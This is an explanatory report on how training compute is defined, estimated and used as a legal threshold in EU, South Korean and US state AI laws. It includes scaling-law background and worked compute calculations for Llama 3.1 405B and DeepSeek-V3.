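# Training compute as an AI compliance metric across countries

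## Training compute and why laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have used compute thresholds, which are cutoffs for this total, to decide which models their safety rules cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), while the threshold in California and New York laws is 10^26.

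The case for using training compute in law is that it is roughly linked to what a model can do, and that a developer can calculate it before the model is tested or even built. It is a count of arithmetic operations, so it does not measure danger directly.

### Operations, and operations per second

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Computers store floating-point numbers in a form of scientific notation, with a string of digits and an exponent that sets where the point goes, so one format can hold both very large and very small values. Adding or multiplying two such numbers counts as one FLOP. Some conventions give other operations more weight. Netlib's *Terms*, a short glossary for scientific computing, counts a division or a square root as four FLOPs and a logarithm as eight. The difference hardly matters for AI, because training consists almost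 entirely of multiplications and additions.

FLOP measures a total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures speed. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's speed is like the speedometer reading. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 A100s running for a week, or 1,000 running for a year, to reach the EU's threshold. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at their peak speed.

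Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, Meta 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, and xAI 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3.

The common abbreviation "FLOPs" can mean either a number of floating-point operations or a number of operations per second. In the comments on a post titled *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"*, one researcher complained that readers often mistook published totals for measures of performance. The confusion can have legal consequences. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set one threshold for the total operations used to train a model and another for the speed of a computing cluster. The second applied to anyone who owned enough hardware, whether or not they had trained a model.

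### The stages of making a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training adjusts these numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, and an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This happens over trillions of tokens. Pretraining a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

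Next, the developer fine-tunes the base model by training it further on a smaller, selected body of data, such as radiological images for a medical product. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may reflect people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers call these two steps post-training, and they usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model performs as they want.

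These later stages used to take little compute compared with pretraining. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. But Bengio and colleagues report that from January 2025 improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to a decision, under pressure from competitors, to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

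The last stage is use, when the trained model runs to answer each request. The compute this takes, called inference compute, is tiny for a single answer compared with a training run, but across hundreds of millions of users it can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude. Reasoning models use more inference compute per request because they work through intermediate steps before they answer.

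### What scaling laws found

The link between compute and capability comes from experiments. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured the loss of each one, a score for how badly it predicts text held back from training. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew. When the developer divides the compute well between the size of the model and the amount of training, the relation is a power law:

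loss ∝ C^(−0.05), where C is training compute.

Because the exponent is so small, the loss falls steadily but slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 per cent, and halving it would take roughly a million times the compute. The design of the network mattered far less. At a fixed number of parameters, making the network deeper and narrower or shallower and wider changed the loss by only a few per cent. A regulator who knew the compute could therefore ignore much of the engineering detail.

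How a developer divides compute between model size and training data affects performance. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they used. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text and outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tasks. A law that ranked models by parameter count would have put Gopher far ahead, while a law based on compute would have treated them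 as equals, which is more accurate but still misses Chinchilla's better performance.

Scaling laws summarize past training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats them as local empirical models because the slope can differ between experimental regimes, and it includes a floor below which loss does not fall. Chinchilla's training budget was about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventeenth of the EU's threshold, so anyone who based a threshold that high on these experiments was extrapolating.

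Loss is also an imperfect guide to capability, meaning the concrete tasks a model can do. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that scoring may explain the jumps but points out that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

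Later work has found test scores more predictable than this debate suggested. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy itself, as measured on standard tests called benchmarks, rises predictably with training compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this practical ceiling to older models and checked it against newer ones. It held steady on four of six benchmarks but kept rising on hard mathematics problems, where the top models scored higher over time with the same compute.

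The link between compute and capability is also much stronger among the leading models than across all models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in score among the best performers, but only about a third across the whole set. Two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turned compute into a score.

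### The case for a threshold in 2024

Most of that evidence did not yet exist when Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, published their defence of compute thresholds in August 2024. The EU's AI Act had just entered into force and the US executive order was still in effect. They argued that more compute goes with lower loss, and that lower loss tends to go with greater capability. More capable models can in turn do more harm, partly because people can misuse them for more dangerous ends and partly because more people rely on them. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that each of these relationships is imperfect and called compute "a very crude proxy for risk", an objection critics had already raised. They preferred it to the alternatives mainly for practical reasons.

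Training compute is quantifiable as a single number, which a developer can calculate cheaply from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use. Benchmarks go out of date, and a developer might lower its score on one without making the model much less capable. Compute is harder to game, because a developer who cuts it while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler recognized that better methods would let developers build more capable models with less compute, but they classed this as gradual progress rather than evasion.

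Laws also use training compute because companies can estimate it before training starts, since large runs cost so much that companies plan them in detail. A regulator can then ask for precautions during the run, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft. Tests of what a model can do aren't possible before training because there is no model to test yet.

The cost of reaching a threshold keeps small developers out of scope. Assuming a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which they called optimistic, Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates cover only the computing for the final run, not salaries or earlier experiments. The protection weakens over time because the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling about every 2.1 years.

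Finally, outsiders might be able to check the figure. Many developers rent their chips from companies that can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or training data. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could build on this, ideally with protocols that protect trade secrets.

They therefore concluded that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter, picking out the few models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations should then determine what safeguards each of those models needs, and a developer should be free to drop the precautions if its model turns out to be harmless. They pointed to similar filters in other laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which places special duties on online platforms with 45 million or more monthly EU users, although a large audience is not a harm in itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*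 reaches much the same conclusion, and suggests that courts could also use compute as evidence of whether a developer should have foreseen a harm.

### Four tests for a number that crosses borders

Training compute can be useful to one regulator even if it is only a rough filter. But it has to pass four tests if a figure that officials in Brussels accept is to mean the same thing to officials in Sacramento. The following sections examine these tests in turn.

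The countries need one definition of training compute. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and another 2 × 10^24 on later stages. The model exceeds a 10^25 threshold only if the law counts the later stages too. The word "floating-point" can also matter. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to write "operations" instead, in case AI training moves to another kind of arithmetic. The US order effectively did this by naming integer operations as well.

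They also need a single way of measuring compute. Two engineers who agree on what to count can still get different totals if one calculates from the model's design and the other from the chips' running time. Heim and Koessler noted that no standard method existed but thought the details were not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold error equals six months of growth, though it can still determine whether the law applies to a model near the threshold.

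Someone must also be able to verify the reported figure against evidence that the developer does not fully control. This is harder when the developer, the chips and the regulator are in different countries.

The last test is whether compute has a stable relation to risk. The same number of operations should indicate roughly the same danger from year to year and from country to country. That depends on both the technology and the place where it is used. Heim and Koessler listed influences on risk that are unrelated to the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. Two countries could therefore face different risks from the same model even if they count its operations identically.

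## The thresholds and what crossing each one triggers

Five jurisdictions use training compute to decide which AI models are subject to extra requirements: the European Union, South Korea, and the US states of California, New York and Illinois. The EU, Korean and Californian rules already apply, and the New York and Illinois rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Four of the five set the threshold at 10^26 operations, but the legal consequences of crossing it differ.

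| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Legal effect | Applies from | Maximum fine | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (Commission guidelines) | 10^23 | Indicates a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, by revising its guidelines |
| EU AI Act (Article 51) | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | As above | The Commission, by delegated act |
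| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | One of three conditions for safety duties | 22 January 2026; most fines deferred for at least a year | KRW 30 million (about $20,000) | The government, by amending its decree |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Part of the definition of a frontier model | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | The state legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Part of the definition of a frontier model | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The state legislature |
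| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Part of the definition of a frontier model | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The state legislature |

### Where 10^26 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced a training compute threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to US policy. Any company training a model with more than that had to report to the federal government on the training, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also set a hardware threshold for computing clusters at a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, which is enough to perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

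The order did not explain these figures, which were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions. GPT-4 was trained with roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, well below the 10^26 that triggered the reporting duty. Two months after the order, EU negotiators settled the terms of the AI Act and chose a threshold ten times lower, which GPT-4 exceeded.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule with the same threshold. It required a licence to export the parameters of an unpublished model trained with 10^26 operations or more. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

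By then, state legislators had taken up the 10^26 figure. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the cost test. No binding federal threshold has replaced Biden's. A later Trump administration order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and left the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

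### The EU's presumption

The AI Act sets duties for every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and heavier duties for those with systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, images or video. This threshold is only indicative, so a model above it that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below it can be if it is general enough. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that a smaller variant of a model still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from met the test.

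The provider, which is the Act's term for whoever puts the model on the market, must then draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists these duties. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

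The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes the 10^25 threshold. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model that has them belongs in the systemic-risk category.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or after it becomes clear that the model will. The two weeks can begin before training ends because companies plan large runs in advance, according to Recital 112 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

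Along with the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The guidelines require the provider to base this argument on what the model can do. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, it rejects the argument and the classification stands. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

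The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, such as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the amount of training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes a large market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and only for new reasons.

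The provider of a model in this category must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, according to the copy of the Act in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Providers that do not follow an approved code must show the Commission that they comply by other means.

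These duties began on 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, had started to use its enforcement powers by September.

### A definition in three US states

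California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The definitions are almost identically worded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California statute, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

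Because the compute threshold is part of the definition, a developer whose model exceeds it can't get an exemption by showing that the model is harmless, and no official can apply the law to a model below it. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

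A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. It then has some basic duties, whatever its size. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over the model that injures someone, and it must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in a specified way, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

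The company has more duties if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a "large frontier developer" must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Its transparency reports must summarize its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

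The main civil penalties in all three statutes apply only to these large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must report incidents, but the attorney general could not seek those penalties if it didn't. California does, however, let employees of any frontier developer sue over retaliation for warning about catastrophic risk.

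The remaining differences matter to a company operating in all three states:

- California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, whereas New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from the point at which the developer has reason to believe that one has occurred. All three shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York and Illinois require large developers to register with the state, disclose their owners and help pay for the programme. A developer that does not register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.
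- Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of the other states has an equivalent.
- New York exempts universities engaged in academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, finds no such limits in the California law.

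The New York limit excludes few major developers in practice. Crowell & Moring read all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the company is based.

New York amended its law before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The original used compute to identify both frontier models and large developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced compute with California's revenue test for identifying large developers. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, so a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

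### One of three conditions in South Korea

The government's decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act sets the threshold for what Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls high-performance AI at a cumulative total of at least 10^26 FLOP. The Act took effect nearly six months after the EU's safety duties on frontier AI began to apply, though Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) reports that South Korean officials presented it as the first law to impose such duties.

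In Korea, crossing the compute threshold is necessary but not sufficient to trigger the duties. *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), from the Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, says the AI must also use state-of-the-art technology and threaten broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights. A model above 10^26 that posed no such threat would not be subject to the Korean duties but would still be a frontier model in California. In the three US states, crossing the threshold is both necessary and sufficient for any foundation model. In the EU it is neither, because the Commission can accept a provider's objection or designate a smaller model.

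Companies that meet all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry has drafted a notice with more detailed rules. Under the version that BSA commented on in August 2026, a company would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its first response within seven days of that report, and give a full account within fifteen.

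The penalties are small compared with the EU's. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), describing the Act's parallel rules for AI in sensitive uses, gives a maximum fine of KRW 30 million, payable only if a business ignores a corrective order. The ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Some foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea, a duty that depends on revenue or on having a million daily Korean users, not on compute.

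China, the United Kingdom and Japan appear to have no law that uses training compute to decide which models it covers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and require a security assessment of those that could sway public opinion. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on voluntary cooperation, and in 2026 Japan added a code of principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI. The UK has no general AI statute, but its AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers.

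### Who can change the numbers

The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware efficiency. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators, which would make the classification less dependent on compute. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the Act.

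Korea sets its compute threshold in a government decree, so ministers can change it without amending the Act. In March 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT set up a working group to consider improvements to the law. BSA, a member of the group, expects it to examine whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion. BSA has asked the ministry to postpone its detailed rules until the review ends.

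The US states gave their agencies less power. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can act on the advice. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that suits the law's purposes. One version of SB 1047 would have let a new state body set the threshold itself from 2027.

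New York's law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and add reporting requirements. The office can't change the 10^26 threshold, which is set in the statute, but it can recommend a new one in the annual reports it must produce from 2028. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency will do the same from 2029. The shared 10^26 thresholds could therefore diverge, since Korea could change its figure by decree, while the three states would each have to pass a bill.

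### A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a California company with annual revenue of $2 billion plans to train a general-purpose language model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and offer it in the EU, California and New York. The company has never trained a larger model.

The model is three times over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will cross the threshold, which probably means before training ends. Because it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative there. Like any provider of general-purpose models, it must produce documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary. The systemic-risk rules add evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity. The maximum fine would be about $60 million, or 3 per cent of its turnover.

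The company could contest the classification. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, so the company might argue that its model is well behind them. Grok-3, released in 2025, used an estimated fifteen times as much compute. But the company would have to show a real difference in capabilities, and a model trained with better methods might not be far behind despite using less compute.

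The same model triggers no obligations under California's SB 53, so the company does not have to publish a transparency report or a safety framework, or report incidents to the state. Its $2 billion in revenue makes no difference, because the revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. The law would cover the model only if the company used more than three times as much compute.

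The answer would change slightly if the company had also trained a model above 10^26. It would be a frontier developer, and SB 53 would encourage but not require it to report critical safety incidents involving the smaller model. The law's whistleblower protections would also cover safety staff who warned of catastrophic risk from the smaller model, because that part of the law refers to foundation models in general.

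The company has no duties under New York's RAISE Act for this model and does not have to register with the Department of Financial Services. If it had a second model above 10^26, it would have to register and publish a framework, but the framework would need to cover only the larger model.

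## How the number of operations is calculated

Developers have to estimate their training compute, because a run on thousands of chips does not produce an exact count of operations. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two methods. The hardware-based method starts from the number of chips and how long they ran. The architecture-based method starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A provider may use either method, or another one, as long as the result is accurate enough.

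### The hardware-based estimate

The hardware-based formula multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second. U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run achieves. If the developer adds chips partway through, it calculates each period separately and sums the results.

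One of the annex's examples is a language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so this figure already combines the number of chips with the running time. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, and the Commission assumes a utilisation of 50 per cent:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

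A developer can take the chip-hours from its records and the peak speed from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is less certain. Chips fall short of their peak speed because they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations can't start until others finish. For example, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a training step of about 20 seconds, chips in the Chinese company DeepSeek's training set-up spent 2 seconds waiting for work.

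*Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range for language models. The Commission's example would come to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 20 per cent and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP at 60 per cent, three times as much.

Developers' own utilisation figures vary less. Meta's first 65-billion-parameter Llama model reached 49 per cent, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). Meta reports 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Utilisation fell from 43 to 41 per cent when Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, because each group of chips then had less data to process at a time. A chip failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation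 by only about 1 per cent.

### The architecture-based estimate

The architecture-based formula needs no information about the chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The annex gives this approximation for some large, dense transformers, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models, and a dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

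The 6 is the number of operations that each parameter requires for each token. Training on a token involves a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, in which the algorithm works out how to change the parameters. Each parameter takes part in three calculations:

- In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations.
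- In the backward pass, the chip works out how the parameter itself should change. It multiplies the error in the output by the same incoming number and adds the product to a total for that parameter, which makes two more.
- The chip also passes the error back to the previous layer, by multiplying it by the parameter and adding the product to another sum. These are the last two.

The backward pass therefore takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, as *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also explains. *AIPerf* (2020), a paper on measuring AI hardware performance, found a ratio of 2.06 by counting the operations a chip carried out while training an image-recognition network.

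Changing the parameters adds very little to the total, because it happens only once per batch of data, and a batch for Llama 3.1 405B contained 16 million tokens. If a developer freezes some parameters so they don't change, Erben and colleagues count four operations for each frozen parameter instead of six, since the chip can skip the second calculation.

*ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on an earlier language model, counted differently. It assumed that the backward pass takes as many operations as the forward pass, which gives a factor of 4 instead of 6 and lowers the total by one-third. It also mentions that one could count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single operation, because chips can carry out both in one instruction. That would halve the total. Anyone comparing a published figure with a legal threshold therefore needs to know which convention the developer used.

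### The permitted error

In its guidelines, the Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. It allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example when a provider makes its estimate before training ends. It also expects providers to document their method, assumptions and the uncertainty of the estimate.

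The margin matters most near a threshold. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, while one that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may have used as little as 9.8 × 10^24, which is below it. The annex has no rule for estimates whose margin extends across the threshold.

### Llama 3.1 405B

The simple formula suits Llama 3.1 405B well because the model is dense. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

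6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the training budget that Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws. The hardware figures also give a plausible training time. Meta's chips each averaged about 400 trillion operations per second in the main configuration, so 16,384 of them would have needed about 67 days.

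The formula leaves out most of the operations in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the others in the text. The number of these operations depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast language models can run, lists the operations in each part of Llama 3, including two items that grow with text length. With the dimensions of the 405B model, these two items add about 4 per cent to the total for texts of 8,192 tokens and about 67 per cent for texts of 131,072 tokens, if each token is compared only with earlier ones.

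Meta used the longer texts for only about 5 per cent of the training, so attention adds about 7 per cent overall. Erben and colleagues reach the same result with a more detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

A footnote in the annex is meant to limit the simple formula to cases where attention is negligible, but nearly every model would pass its test. The test requires a model to have far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For an input of 131,072 tokens, one-twelfth is about 11,000, and even small language models have many millions of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the annex cites for the formula, instead compared one-twelfth of the input length with the width of the model's layers. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, which is far above one-twelfth of 8,192 tokens (about 680) but not far above one-twelfth of 131,072.

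### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 requires more care because it uses only a small part of itself for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters belong to separate blocks called experts. In most layers, the model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that handles every token. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) gives a total of 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The other parameters do no arithmetic for that token, so the calculation leaves them out:

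6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The annex defines P as the total number of parameters, which is correct for the dense models the formula is meant for. A provider that applied the formula to a mixture-of-experts model without adjusting it would get the wrong answer.

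In practice, researchers use the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calculates 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large using the model's 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion. Using all 400 billion would have given 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate can be checked against the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek also reports for pretraining. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, made to comply with US export rules. The H800 has the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100, 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed throughout, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations, so a total of 3.3 × 10^24 implies a utilisation of 35 per cent, well within the usual range.

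*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check with its own formulas, which gave 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reports 2.8 million chip-hours for all stages of training. These checks show that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another, but outsiders have disputed them, and DeepSeek says they exclude earlier research and experiments.

The utilisation of 35 per cent is relative to the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek carried out most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast. Relative to the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only about 17 per cent.

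Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek give two higher utilisation figures, both relative to the 16-bit peak. Utilisation was 39 per cent if the count for attention includes only comparisons between each token and earlier ones, and 44 per cent if it includes comparisons between all pairs of tokens. Combined with the reported chip-hours, these figures give totals of 3.7 × 10^24 and 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The same run can therefore have three totals, the highest about a quarter above the lowest, and all are within the Commission's margin.

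### Choices that change the total

| Choice | Treatment in the EU guidelines | Possible effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Number precision | All precisions count equally | Twofold error in a hardware-based estimate that uses the wrong peak speed |
| Integer operations | Not addressed | Little today, but large if developers start to train with integers |
| Recomputed activations | Excluded | Up to one-third more if included |
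| Total or active parameters | Formula given only for dense models | 18-fold for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Attention | Treated as negligible for large models | 7 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B; 12 to 26 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Generating training data | Included if the data are not public | From one-third more to several hundred times more |

A computer can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. The EU guidelines count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so number precision doesn't change an estimate based on the model's architecture.

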